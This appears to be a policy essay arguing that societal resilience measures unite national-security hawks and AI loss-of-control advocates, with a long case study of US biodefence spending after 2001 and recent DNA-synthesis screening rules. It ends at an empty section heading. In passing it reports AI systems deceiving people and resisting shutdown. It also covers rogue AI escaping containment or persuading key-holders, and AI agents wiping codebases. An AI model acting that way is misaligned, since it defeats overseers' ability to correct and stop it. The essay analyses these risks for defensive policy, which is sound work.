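# Resilience as common ground between national-security hawks and loss-of-control advocates

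## The two camps and the measures they share

National-security hawks and loss-of-control advocates both try to shape government policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The hawks are officials, legislators and analysts who worry most that a hostile state, above all China, will gain from AI or attack with it. Loss-of-control advocates are people and organisations who worry most that AI systems will act against human intentions in ways humans cannot stop. The two groups often disagree about how fast to build AI, but they support many of the same protections, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking advanced chips, securing AI laboratories and repairing vulnerable software. Most of these protections build resilience, which is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. A shared measure is a policy that both groups support, whatever their reasons.

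### Who belongs to each camp

The hawkish outlook is clearest in plans to win the AI race. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) criticises this proposal as an invitation to sabotage. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan ties national advantage to rapid development and deployment, according to *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND. The plan also takes some account of danger, calling for the government to be at the forefront of testing the most capable models for national-security risks.

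Loss-of-control advocates start from the risk that an AI system itself escapes human control. In *Building global resilience to AI risks*, the philanthropic funder Founders Pledge wants to raise the "takeover threshold", the level of capability an AI system would need to disempower humanity. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, begins with experiments in which AI systems deceived people or resisted shutdown, and asks what governments should do once a system is already outside anyone's control. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the three most-cited AI researchers, have all called runaway AI self-improvement a credible risk that could lead to human extinction.

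Some people belong to both camps. Mark Beall, who worked on AI at the Pentagon, told an audience of technologists in May 2025 that America is in two races, one against China and one against its own creations. He said, "We must dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second" (Beall 2025, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*). He called for export controls, military deterrence, power grids that can withstand attacks at machine speed, alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and a treaty with Beijing. Some funding also connects the two camps. Founders Pledge gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could spot and contain early AI "warning shots".

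Beall's example is weak evidence of how people who hold only one of the two fears will behave when they have to pay for protection against the other. He holds both, so he naturally wants protection against both.

### What resilience covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment from February 2026 with over 100 expert contributors, groups resilience measures by whether they help resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. Resistance measures, such as a DNA supplier screening its orders, make a shock less likely or less severe. Absorption measures keep vital services running during the shock, for example by dividing a network into segments so that an infection in one does not stop the rest. Recovery measures include offline backups and vaccine stockpiles. Adaptation measures change the system afterwards, through insurance, new standards or a duty to report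 incidents.

Whether the definition includes "resist" determines whether DNA screening counts as resilience, because screening works before anything has gone wrong. The glossary of the same volume leaves the word out, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps it. Founders Pledge uses "resilience" much more narrowly, to mean stopping a global catastrophe from becoming an existential one. Under the broad definition, which includes "resist", hardening (making a particular target, such as a laboratory or a power grid, more difficult to attack) is a form of resistance. Chip tracking and laboratory security are borderline cases, because both camps ask for them but neither appears among the example measures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

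A developer prevents harm from AI by training a model to refuse certain requests, or by not releasing it. Resilience changes the model's surroundings so that a failure of those efforts does less damage. Retaliation works by making an enemy hold back for fear of what will follow. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues ends its operators did not authorize and resists correction, may have nothing that anyone can threaten. A low chance of success could still deter it, and Gruetzemacher argues that strong defences would do so by making a takeover harder to plan. Strategists call this approach, which requires no counterattack, deterrence by denial.

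### One defence, three attackers

A hostile state, a terrorist group and a rogue AI may have different goals, but they need many of the same inputs, such as biological material, computing power and access to someone else's network. Controls on these inputs can work even when nobody knows who is trying to get them. Jackson counts this among the main attractions of resilience, since investigators may take a long time to establish whether a person, a government or an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) caused an incident. Governments can't use most of their other tools until they know.

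The protection is uneven, though. The table shows how each measure should work against each attacker, inferred from the inputs that attacker needs. Model weights, in the third row, are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

| Measure | Hostile state | Terrorist group | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Weak: a state can make its own DNA | Strong where the group has to buy | Helps while the AI depends on a supplier |
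| Chip tracking | Slows smuggling, but misses chips the state makes itself | Keeps large computing clusters out of reach | Shows where a fugitive system could run, but misses one on lawfully held chips |
| Security for model weights | Hard: the best-resourced spies may still get in | Realistic | Blocks a model from copying itself out, unless it already has an insider's access |
| Software repair | Closes the cheap routes; a state may hoard unknown flaws | Closes most routes | Closes the same routes, though the AI may find new ones quickly |
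| Shutdown and fallback plans | Keep services going after an attack | Same benefit | Cut the system off, unless copies survive elsewhere |

These measures are best suited to defending against terrorists, because states have their own laboratories and factories, and a rogue AI may start out inside the defended perimeter. Evidence could change this assessment, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete research on whether most resilience measures work against AI-related harm. It also warns that defensive tools can help attackers, who can use the same software that defenders use to find flaws.

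A far superior AI might make every measure in the table irrelevant. Beall says of an escaped superintelligence that "no firewall can contain it", and Hendrycks and colleagues compare containing one to a group of three-year-olds trying to contain an adult. If they are right, hardening would cause a short delay at best, and the only effective defence is not to build such a system.

Gruetzemacher replies that defenders do not have to outthink the machine if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can overcome, such as a power switch that only a human hand can move, or hardware that accepts only commands with the right cryptographic key. Each such barrier may shift a scenario from one where regaining control is impossible to one where it is extremely costly. He builds on RAND work that aims to push a superintelligent attacker towards methods with a real chance of failure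 or detection, such as persuading people. The weak point is whoever holds the key, because a very capable system might persuade that person. Founders Pledge therefore wants to train people in important positions to resist bribery and blackmail. Gruetzemacher's argument seems good for systems somewhat beyond human ability but weaker as the gap widens.

Gruetzemacher argues that stopping a rogue AI might require leaders to switch off networks or even power stations, and that they will hesitate if the shutdown itself would kill people. Spare capacity in food, medicine and electricity makes that order easier to give. This part of the case should also appeal to hawks, because a country that expects a Chinese attack on its grid wants the same spare capacity.

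### "Superintelligence Strategy"

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known attempt to address both camps. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group that campaigns on extinction risk. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired a US commission on AI and national security. Wang led Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, when the paper was published. *Superintelligence Strategy* names three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that slip out of control. Including the third threat puts the loss-of-control argument in military terms, because if one state loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority, every other state is in danger as well.

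Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy with three parts. The first is deterrence through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which a state that bids for sole dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage the project, by spying and hacking if possible and by striking data centres if not. The second is nonproliferation, which keeps chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small rogue states. The third is competitiveness, which covers drones, domestic chip factories and legal duties for AI agents. They prescribe nonproliferation against an AI agent that somebody has let loose, but deterrence against a runaway cycle of automated AI research, in which they think loss of control would be "highly likely and the default".

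So a hawk gets export controls and a military doctrine, and a loss-of-control advocate gets a way to slow the race, but the strategy does less for resilience. It rests on mutual vulnerability, much as the 1972 treaty against missile defences did, and therefore proposes that states agree not to fortify giant data centres. It also argues that security strong enough to keep out a superpower is implausible, because it could take years and would drive away Chinese nationals, who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. It recommends instead that laboratories be able to withstand well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders, which will seem inadequate to a hawk whose main fear is Chinese theft.

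They are also pessimistic about defence in general. Operators of power and water systems can leave software unrepaired for years, and a virus spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure. They therefore want to limit who gets the dangerous tools, which helps explain why their plan favours chip tracking and gives little attention to the recovery side of resilience.

### Jackson's case for endurance

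Jackson, writing in July 2026, makes a more direct appeal to self-interest. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, whatever safety devices they have. AI agents have already wiped company codebases and leaked sensitive information. Jackson expects such accidents to become a permanent part of doing business as firms connect more agents to more systems.

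Jackson then splits the AI race into a sprint to the most advanced systems and a marathon in which countries collect the benefits and suffer the accidents. A country's result in the marathon is its net benefit, added up over years. He sketches four futures, ranging from damage that slightly reduces the gains to damage that greatly exceeds them, and draws a notional graph for each of the middle two. In both graphs, the loser of the sprint gets the technology later but suffers 5 per cent less damage from it, and eventually pulls ahead.

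Invented figures show that the value of cutting accident losses by 5 per cent depends on how large those losses are. Suppose AI brings each of two countries 100 a year, and accidents cost the leader 95, so that it keeps 5. Its more resilient rival starts five years later, loses 90.25 and keeps 9.75. The rival's running total overtakes the leader's a little over ten years after the leader began. If accidents cost the leader only 20, the leader keeps 80 a year and the rival 81, and overtaking takes 405 years. If they cost the leader 110, both countries lose money every year, though the rival loses less. The 5 per cent edge is therefore decisive only when accidents cost nearly as much as AI brings in. These figures also leave out the cost of resilience. In the first case, a rival that spends more than 4.75 a year on it loses its advantage.

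This gives hawks reason to pay for some protection against rogue AI. Jackson's policy list includes manual fallbacks for power and communications, limits on what agents may do, and the ability to cut off one misbehaving system in a data centre without closing the whole site. All of these would help against a rogue AI of modest ability. They would also protect a country from accidents that begin in a rival's laboratories, which hawks should find persuasive.

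The argument does not hold for the worst cases. Jackson deliberately sets extinction aside, though he says nobody should ignore it, and he concedes that relative advantage may seem a misplaced idea if humanity's survival is at stake. A country gains an edge from resilience only if its rivals have less of it, whereas loss-of-control advocates want China to be well protected too. An AI that no one can stop would leave no country with an edge. The argument also will not persuade a hawk who believes that the winner of the sprint gains lasting military dominance, because that hawk does not expect a long competition.

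Hendrycks and colleagues offer a better reason for those cases: self-preservation, which, unlike competitive advantage, can justify protecting a rival. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States started a programme to help secure Russian nuclear and chemical material, because unsecured uranium threatened Americans whoever owned it.

### Agreement without shared reasons

In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people who differ on principles can still agree on what to do. In what he called an incompletely theorized agreement, the parties accept a decision and leave the reasons for it open. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example. Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*, hoping to reconcile researchers worried about present harms with those worried about distant ones. Such agreements suit cases where the dispute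 will not end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas also cite the researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that measures for long-term resilience often bring near-term benefits, so their supporters need not agree on the deeper purpose. This suggestion fits hawks and loss-of-control advocates rather well.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement has drawbacks. Nobody has mapped its limits, so it may break without warning when circumstances change. Agreeing quickly can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is agreement on a vague principle with no policy attached. "Resilience" could become such a principle, because two people can support it while one means missile defence and the other means an off switch, and they might not discover the difference until someone drafts a bill.

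In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle offered a less flattering model. Baptists and bootleggers both favour laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists object to drinking, which gives politicians a respectable reason for the law, while the bootleggers sell more when the shops are shut. Hawks and loss-of-control advocates both look more like the Baptists, since they appear to believe what they say. The bootleggers, if there are any, are more likely to be firms that sell security services or screening software, or an AI company whose smaller competitors could not afford to comply with a new rule. Their support is useful, but they will favour the version of a measure that is profitable for them, which may not be the one that protects best.

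### When the money runs short

Both models deal with why people agree that a measure is good, but setting a budget also requires deciding which measure comes first. Public money for this work has been modest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, awarded by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. The largest sum on the report's list is a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, though that covers other causes as well. Resilience is hard to fund because everyone shares its benefits, so no single firm or agency has much reason to pay for it.

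When money is limited, two camps that want the same measures may still fund different ones. In a hypothetical example, four measures cost 30 each, and both camps want all four. Hawks put chip tracking first, followed by cyber defence, DNA screening and shutdown plans. Loss-of-control advocates put shutdown plans first, followed by DNA screening, chip tracking and cyber defence. Each camp buys from the top of its own list until the money runs out.

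| Budget | Hawks choose | Loss-of-control advocates choose | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | All four | All four | Four |
| 90 | Chip tracking, cyber defence, DNA screening | Shutdown plans, DNA screening, chip tracking | Chip tracking, DNA screening |
| 60 | Chip tracking, cyber defence | Shutdown plans, DNA screening | None |

Everyone's opinions stay the same from row to row. A survey asking whether each measure was worthwhile would find complete agreement at every budget, which is a reason to be wary of joint letters and long lists of shared recommendations.

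With a budget of 60, the camps can still strike a bargain. They could fund chip tracking and shutdown plans, so that each camp gets its favourite and pays for something it ranks lower. Or they could fund chip tracking and DNA screening, the pair they had in common at 90. The hawks would then avoid paying for the measure they value least, but the loss-of-control advocates would not get their first choice. The first bargain is fragile if the two measures are funded in different years, because once the hawks have chip tracking, they have little reason beyond their reputation to vote for shutdown plans.

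Some measures do not compete for public money because companies pay for them. If chipmakers pay for tracking and DNA suppliers pay for screening, a public budget of 60 covers the other two measures, and the camps agree on everything again. The companies may then oppose the measures they have to pay for.

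## An earlier coalition: American biodefence after 2001

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the American post. *Anthrax Bioterrorism* (Hughes and Gerberding, 2002) counted 22 cases and five deaths. Defence officials feared a much larger attack and wanted to stockpile vaccines and drugs before it came. Public-health workers wanted laboratories, vaccines and disease surveillance that would help in any outbreak, deliberate or not, and a single biodefence budget seemed likely to fund both groups' plans.

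*Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* describes how separate teams dealt with epidemics, toxic spills and hurricanes before 2001. President Clinton had pushed for a stockpile of medicines in 1998, reportedly after reading a novel about bioterrorism, but few politicians gave the subject much attention. After the anthrax letters, Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 almost unanimously.

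The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, added up federal spending on defence against biological weapons. The table gives its figures in millions of dollars by fiscal year, which starts the previous October.

| Department | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 324 | 2,980 | 4,035 | 3,704 |
| Defense | 734 | 1,046 | 1,053 | 1,246 |
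| All others | 269 | 944 | 516 | 2,256 |
| Total | 1,327 | 4,970 | 5,604 | 7,206 |

Total spending rose more than fivefold in three years. The Pentagon's part less than doubled, while the health department's grew elevenfold, which gave health officials a strong reason to join the coalition. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) gives a narrower total of $72.1 billion for 2001 to 2013, which excludes programmes that protect only troops.

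Some of this money went where public-health workers wanted it. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public-health laboratories, notes that a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill of January 2002 set aside $1.1 billion for preparedness, disease surveillance, computer networks and spare hospital capacity. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public-health laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and began offering 24-hour service. The same history describes this surge in laboratory spending as brief.

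### The dual-benefit argument

Officials defended the spending by saying that preparing for an attack also protects people from natural disease. Laboratories have to identify the germ and hospitals have to treat patients wherever the germ came from.

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) made the fullest version of this case. NIAID is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and handled about 95 per cent of NIH's biodefence money. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) pointed out that bacteria share many biological mechanisms, so research on a potential weapon can explain how ordinary infections work. A smallpox drug that blocks signals inside the patient's own cells might also stop several other families of virus. NIAID's list of priority germs included influenza, salmonella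 and drug-resistant tuberculosis, which kill people even when nobody uses them as weapons.

The argument let each side support the budget for its own reasons, making it a good example of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement. The argument was also largely true of the programmes Congress funded. Sell and Watson found that $64.9 billion of the $78.8 billion budgeted from 2001 to 2014, or 82 per cent, went to programmes with some purpose besides biodefence. But they counted a programme's whole budget if it had any such purpose, however small, so their figure doesn't show how much of the money went to each purpose.

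The second benefit also varied widely from item to item. An extra hospital bed is useful in any epidemic, and basic research may be useful eventually. But a dose of smallpox vaccine works only against smallpox and a few related viruses, and the World Health Organization had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. That may be why the first serious trouble came over smallpox vaccine.

### The smallpox campaign of 2003

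On 13 December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the government would offer smallpox vaccine to civilians who would be first to respond to an attack. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), officials planned to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in 30 days, then up to 10 million other health and emergency workers, and finally any member of the public who insisted.

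In June 2002 the government's own vaccine advisers had recommended vaccinating far fewer people, up to 20,000, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*. In October they raised this to 500,000, because patients would go to the nearest emergency department rather than a designated smallpox hospital. Their chairman called the new figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation based on roughly 5,100 hospitals with 100 people each. White House officials had already suggested 500,000, and some observers wondered whether the advisers had come under pressure.

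Vaccination began on 24 January 2003. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) that 31,297 people had received the vaccine by the tenth week, about 6 per cent of the target. By 25 July, the Institute of Medicine counted 38,004. Five people nationwide were vaccinated in August 2004, and the total was still below 40,000 at the end of that year.

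The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran the campaign, later distanced itself from the original number. In Government Executive's *CDC says it never aimed for 500,000 smallpox vaccinations* (2003), a CDC spokesman said that states and cities had only estimated that they would need between 400,000 and 500,000 vaccinations. This distinction is rather thin, because GAO found that CDC had defined its national target as the sum of those local figures. CDC later said that as few as 50,000 might be enough.

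Health workers had not opposed vaccination at first. In two surveys from late 2002, 61 and 73 per cent of the doctors, nurses and other staff who replied said they would take the smallpox vaccine. They knew it carried some danger. Experience up to the 1960s suggested 14 to 52 life-threatening reactions and one or two deaths for every million people vaccinated for the first time. At those rates, vaccinating 500,000 people would cause 7 to 26 life-threatening reactions and perhaps one death. Many people would accept that risk to prepare for a likely attack, but nobody would tell them how likely an attack was. Bush said the government had no information that a release was imminent, while the CDC kept pressing the states to hurry.

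Other things made volunteers more reluctant. The campaign coincided with the invasion of Iraq, and many people assumed the two were connected. In late March three recently vaccinated people died of heart attacks. Later research found no more heart attacks than expected without the vaccine. But doctors were also finding cases of heart inflammation that the vaccine probably did cause. Congress did not pass a compensation plan for injured volunteers until April. Weekly vaccinations fell from between 3,000 and 5,000 to a few hundred.

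The armed forces did not have this difficulty because they could order vaccination. A separate review of the military programme, also titled *Smallpox Vaccination*, reports that the Pentagon had vaccinated more than 500,000 of its personnel by October 2003. A civilian campaign needed volunteers and willing hospitals, so it depended on persuading them that the threat was real.

Local health departments bore much of the burden. In a March 2003 survey by their national association, 79 per cent of respondents said that smallpox work had harmed their other bioterrorism preparations. Some delayed childhood vaccinations or cancelled family planning clinics, and one county had to fight a tuberculosis outbreak while the smallpox campaign occupied its staff. Here the second benefit was negative, because preparing for an attack left people less protected against ordinary disease.

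The campaign clearly failed to meet its target of 500,000 people, but it vaccinated nearly twice as many as the advisers had first recommended. Half of those vaccinated by the tenth week lived in eight states. Public-health leaders had agreed to a small campaign for specialist teams, and the White House then announced a very large one. Both sides supported "smallpox vaccination", but they disagreed by a factor of 25 about how many people to vaccinate, or by a factor of 500 if the later stage for 10 million people is included.

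### Project BioShield

A drug company has little reason to develop a treatment for a disease that almost nobody catches. The government tried to solve this with the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which set money aside in advance to buy such treatments. Congress provided $5.6 billion for ten years. According to Sell and Watson, the instalments were $885 million in 2004, about $2.5 billion in 2005 and about $2.2 billion in 2009.

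*The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, an academic article on medicines as instruments of defence, reports that BioShield added 11 new products to the national stockpile. By then, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health department's agency for developing and buying these products, had signed or completed contracts worth more than $2 billion. The contracts covered anthrax vaccines and antitoxins, botulism treatments, smallpox vaccine, and defences against radiological, nuclear and chemical threats. The federal government bought tens of millions of doses. The article adds that BioShield's success is still debated.

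None of those contracts covers influenza or tuberculosis, so Sell and Watson class BioShield as purely biodefence. It accounts for about two-fifths of all the funding in that class. The dual-benefit argument hardly applies to BioShield. The better defence is that companies already have customers for influenza vaccine, so a public fund should buy products that have no other buyer.

BioShield probably caused less resentment than the smallpox campaign because it did not take nurses away from clinics. But it did create later costs, because medicines expire and somebody has to replace them or let the protection lapse. The stockpile had its own annual budget for buying and storing supplies, for which the White House requested $510 million in 2014, $38 million less than the year before. Each new product for a rare threat left less room in that budget for anything else.

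### The microbiologists' letter

In February 2005, 758 microbiologists sent an open letter to Elias Zerhouni, the director of NIH, and *Science* published it on 4 March. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter. The signatories had received NIH grants in microbiology or helped to judge applications for them. They objected to the priority given to research "of high biodefense, but low public health significance" (quoted in *Biologists criticize NIH focus*, The Daily Princetonian, 2005).

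Ebright had counted grants in NIH's public database from before and after the change in priorities. The first three columns below come from the letter. The last column compares grants per year, because NIAID objected that the second period was eight months shorter than the first.

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely biological weapons | 33 | 497 | 17 times as many |
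| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | 16% fewer |
| Model microbes, used for basic research | 490 | 289 | 32% fewer |

Without the correction, the two declines are 27 and 41 per cent. NIAID was therefore right that the method exaggerated the declines, but they are still substantial.

NIAID's stronger objection was that the letter covered grants from only four review panels, while the number of panels handling NIAID's work on bacterial physiology had grown from 21 to 30. Grants that moved to another panel would therefore look as if they had disappeared.

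NIAID's main reply was that the biodefence money, about $1.5 billion a year from 2003, was an addition to its budget. Its figures support this. Spending on everything except biodefence rose 52 per cent, from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005. Most of that growth came before 2004. It then slowed to about 4 per cent a year, but growth slowed in the rest of NIH too. Research project grants outside biodefence fell from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, which NIAID attributed to inflation and a flat budget. Biodefence project grants rose from 491 to 887 over the same two years.

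Biodefence money was usually added to existing funding, with at least one exception. On instructions from the White House budget office, NIAID took $233 million from existing grants to obtain stocks of an experimental anthrax vaccine.

Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, also argued that refusing the money would not have helped research on syphilis. The government had decided to spend it on biodefence, and another department would have done so without NIH's scientists or its usual grant reviews, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. He seems right about the money, but his argument doesn't settle whether researchers left other fields for biodefence. NIAID welcomed the "additional opportunities" that biodefence gave to experienced scientists from elsewhere. The budget for ordinary bacteriology could grow while fewer of the field's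 best researchers applied for it.

Outsiders could not easily tell who was right. Miller (2005) examined both sets of data in *Biodefense spending by the numbers* and concluded that they gave no clear picture. In *NIH scientists criticize agency*, Miller reported that another 77 scientists, employed by NIH, had joined the criticism and that Zerhouni had agreed to meet the organisers.

Better data on grants would not have ended the quarrel, because the two sides weighed threats differently. Bonnie Bassler, a Princeton microbiologist who signed the letter, compared the five deaths from the anthrax letters with the huge numbers of people who die each year from malaria, cholera and other infections. A *Washington Post* editorial accused the protesters of failing to understand what security officials were saying about al-Qaeda. *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005), from the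 Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reprinted two replies from scientists. Bassler's comparison is a good argument about present harm, but past deaths are a poor guide to an attack that might be a thousand times worse. The security officials' reasoning was also flawed, because they could justify almost any sum by imagining a large enough attack.

### The turn to "all hazards"

In 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. It covered emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural", and so wrote the dual-benefit argument into law. The act also led to the creation of BARDA, whose mission included pandemic influenza and newly emerging diseases as well as weapons.

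New antibiotics are an example of what the wider mission could achieve, since public-health workers and defence officials both had good reason to want them. Bacteria that resist existing drugs are a daily problem in hospitals, and a new antibiotic might also treat the victims of an attack. BARDA began a programme against resistant bacteria in 2010 and had awarded $959 million for antibiotic development by 2019, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*.

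The new wording did less for the local services that public-health workers had hoped to build. Sell and Watson report that the White House's budget proposal for 2014 included $250 million for BioShield. The same proposal would have cut the hospital preparedness programme by $122.5 million, to 46 per cent below its 2006 level, and left preparedness grants to states and cities 30 per cent below their 2002 level, before allowing for inflation. A year earlier, Congress had renewed BioShield and suggested $2.8 billion for its next five years, in a law that again had "all hazards" in its title.

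By 2017 more of the money went to general preparedness. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated that year's total at $12.9 billion, using a broader definition that included nuclear and chemical threats. More than half went to programmes that addressed several dangers at once. About 20 per cent of the total went to programmes for radiological and nuclear threats, 13 per cent to bioterrorism, 3 per cent to chemical threats, and 10 per cent to pandemic influenza and emerging disease. Threat-specific programmes therefore still spent between three and four times as much on the dangers that mainly worry defence officials as on natural epidemics.

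### What each side got

Defence officials got a stockpile of medicines that ordinary customers would never have paid for, and the security side's list of threats determined what the government bought. NIAID's top category of dangerous agents included smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague, and BioShield's purchases included products against the first three. The security side had much less success when it needed civilians to take part, as in the smallpox campaign.

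Public-health workers gained more from research than from purchasing. NIAID reported that its spending on tuberculosis outside its own laboratories rose by 105 per cent between 2000 and 2004, and its spending on salmonella by 270 per cent. Biodefence funded part of this increase, but much of it came from a general doubling of NIH's budget. Laboratories improved, at least for a while, and the later antibiotic programme was also a gain.

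The all-hazards law only partly repaired the split, because it widened the official purpose of the spending without giving the two sides' projects equally secure funding. Congress had appropriated BioShield's first $5.6 billion in advance, for use over ten years, while state and hospital grants needed a new decision every year, and they shrank. The grants paid for trained staff and spare capacity, which, like BioShield's products, have few private buyers, because a hospital earns nothing from a bed it keeps empty for an epidemic. If BioShield was justified because government should buy what the market won't, the grants were equally justified.

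## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, long molecules that carry genetic instructions in the sequence of their chemical units. A laboratory can send a supplier that sequence as a text file and receive the molecule by post. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and study genes, but someone could also try to use it to build a dangerous germ. Screening needs far less public money than vaccine stockpiles or spare hospital beds because the companies that sell synthetic DNA do most of the checking.

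Concern about the trade in synthetic DNA is older than today's AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private developers wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and in 2009 suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to run voluntary checks.

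### How a supplier checks an order

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs the American DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, describes the usual procedure. The supplier first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, looking for "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic material linked to something dangerous. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order such a sequence, so if there is a match, the supplier investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use. It then either makes the DNA or refuses and loses the sale.

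The customer check often depends on personal judgement, so two careful suppliers could reach different decisions about the same person. Gammack wants objective standards that an auditor could apply.

Comparing orders with a database works best when a threat resembles an entry in it. AI tools can now design sequences unlike anything in nature, and some of these could keep a dangerous function while being harder to recognise. Researchers in the United States, Switzerland and Britain found such weaknesses in existing screening systems and helped to fix them. Gammack argues that future systems should predict a sequence's function as well as check what it resembles.

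Screening also doesn't close every route to a dangerous pathogen. But if a rogue AI had to order synthetic DNA, the customer check would at least involve a person or institution that might notice something wrong.

### The federal framework and its replacement

In April 2024 the White House science office made screening a condition of federal money for life-science research. Its framework let grant holders buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the rules, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR). On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

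The replacement took a long time. On 24 June 2026, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to the director of the science office about AI and the trade in synthetic DNA. In early October, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a stricter standard would take effect on 13 October. It would require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resembled nothing on a government list. The government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

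The White House published its new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November, 15 months after the president's own deadline. The fullest account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works on nuclear and biological dangers. When the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that sets technical standards, must have verified those suppliers' screening software. Suppliers must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

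The new policy is stricter than the 2024 framework. NIST will test suppliers by posing as an attacker, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers' word. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must run only jobs authorised by verified software, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

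None of this binds a private laboratory that takes no federal money. A supplier that sells to both federally funded laboratories and others may decide to screen everyone, but one whose customers take no federal money has little reason to pay for screening. A later president could also weaken the policy without asking Congress.

### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. The bill would cover private buyers too. It would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the equipment to make it, to people in the United States, so foreign suppliers with American customers would have to comply.

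The bill gives the Secretary of Commerce a year to write the rules. The secretary would draw up a list of sequences of concern, with a fast procedure for adding new ones. Suppliers would have to screen orders against the list and verify who their customers are and whether they have a legitimate reason to buy. A shared system would let suppliers compare information about suspicious orders without exposing customers' private data. Auditors would inspect suppliers and test them at random intervals, and a supplier that failed would get a grace period before losing its approved status. The secretary would have to review the rules at least every two years.

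The Attorney General could sue a supplier that broke the screening or customer rules. A court could order the supplier to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. Both limits would rise with inflation. The bill would also require recipients of federal funds to buy only from compliant suppliers, but it sets no penalty for those who don't. Its enforcement clause refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that doesn't exist.

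Several provisions are meant to keep the burden low. Universities with good records could get faster reviews, and plainly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. NIST would also run a "sandbox", a controlled setting where companies, academics and officials could test biosecurity tools and ways of governing biotechnology, and would report each year on any promising methods. The White House science office would have 90 days to review all federal biosecurity oversight and plan how to simplify it. The senators describe screening as a stopgap until that broader strategy is ready.

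### Why each group supports mandatory screening

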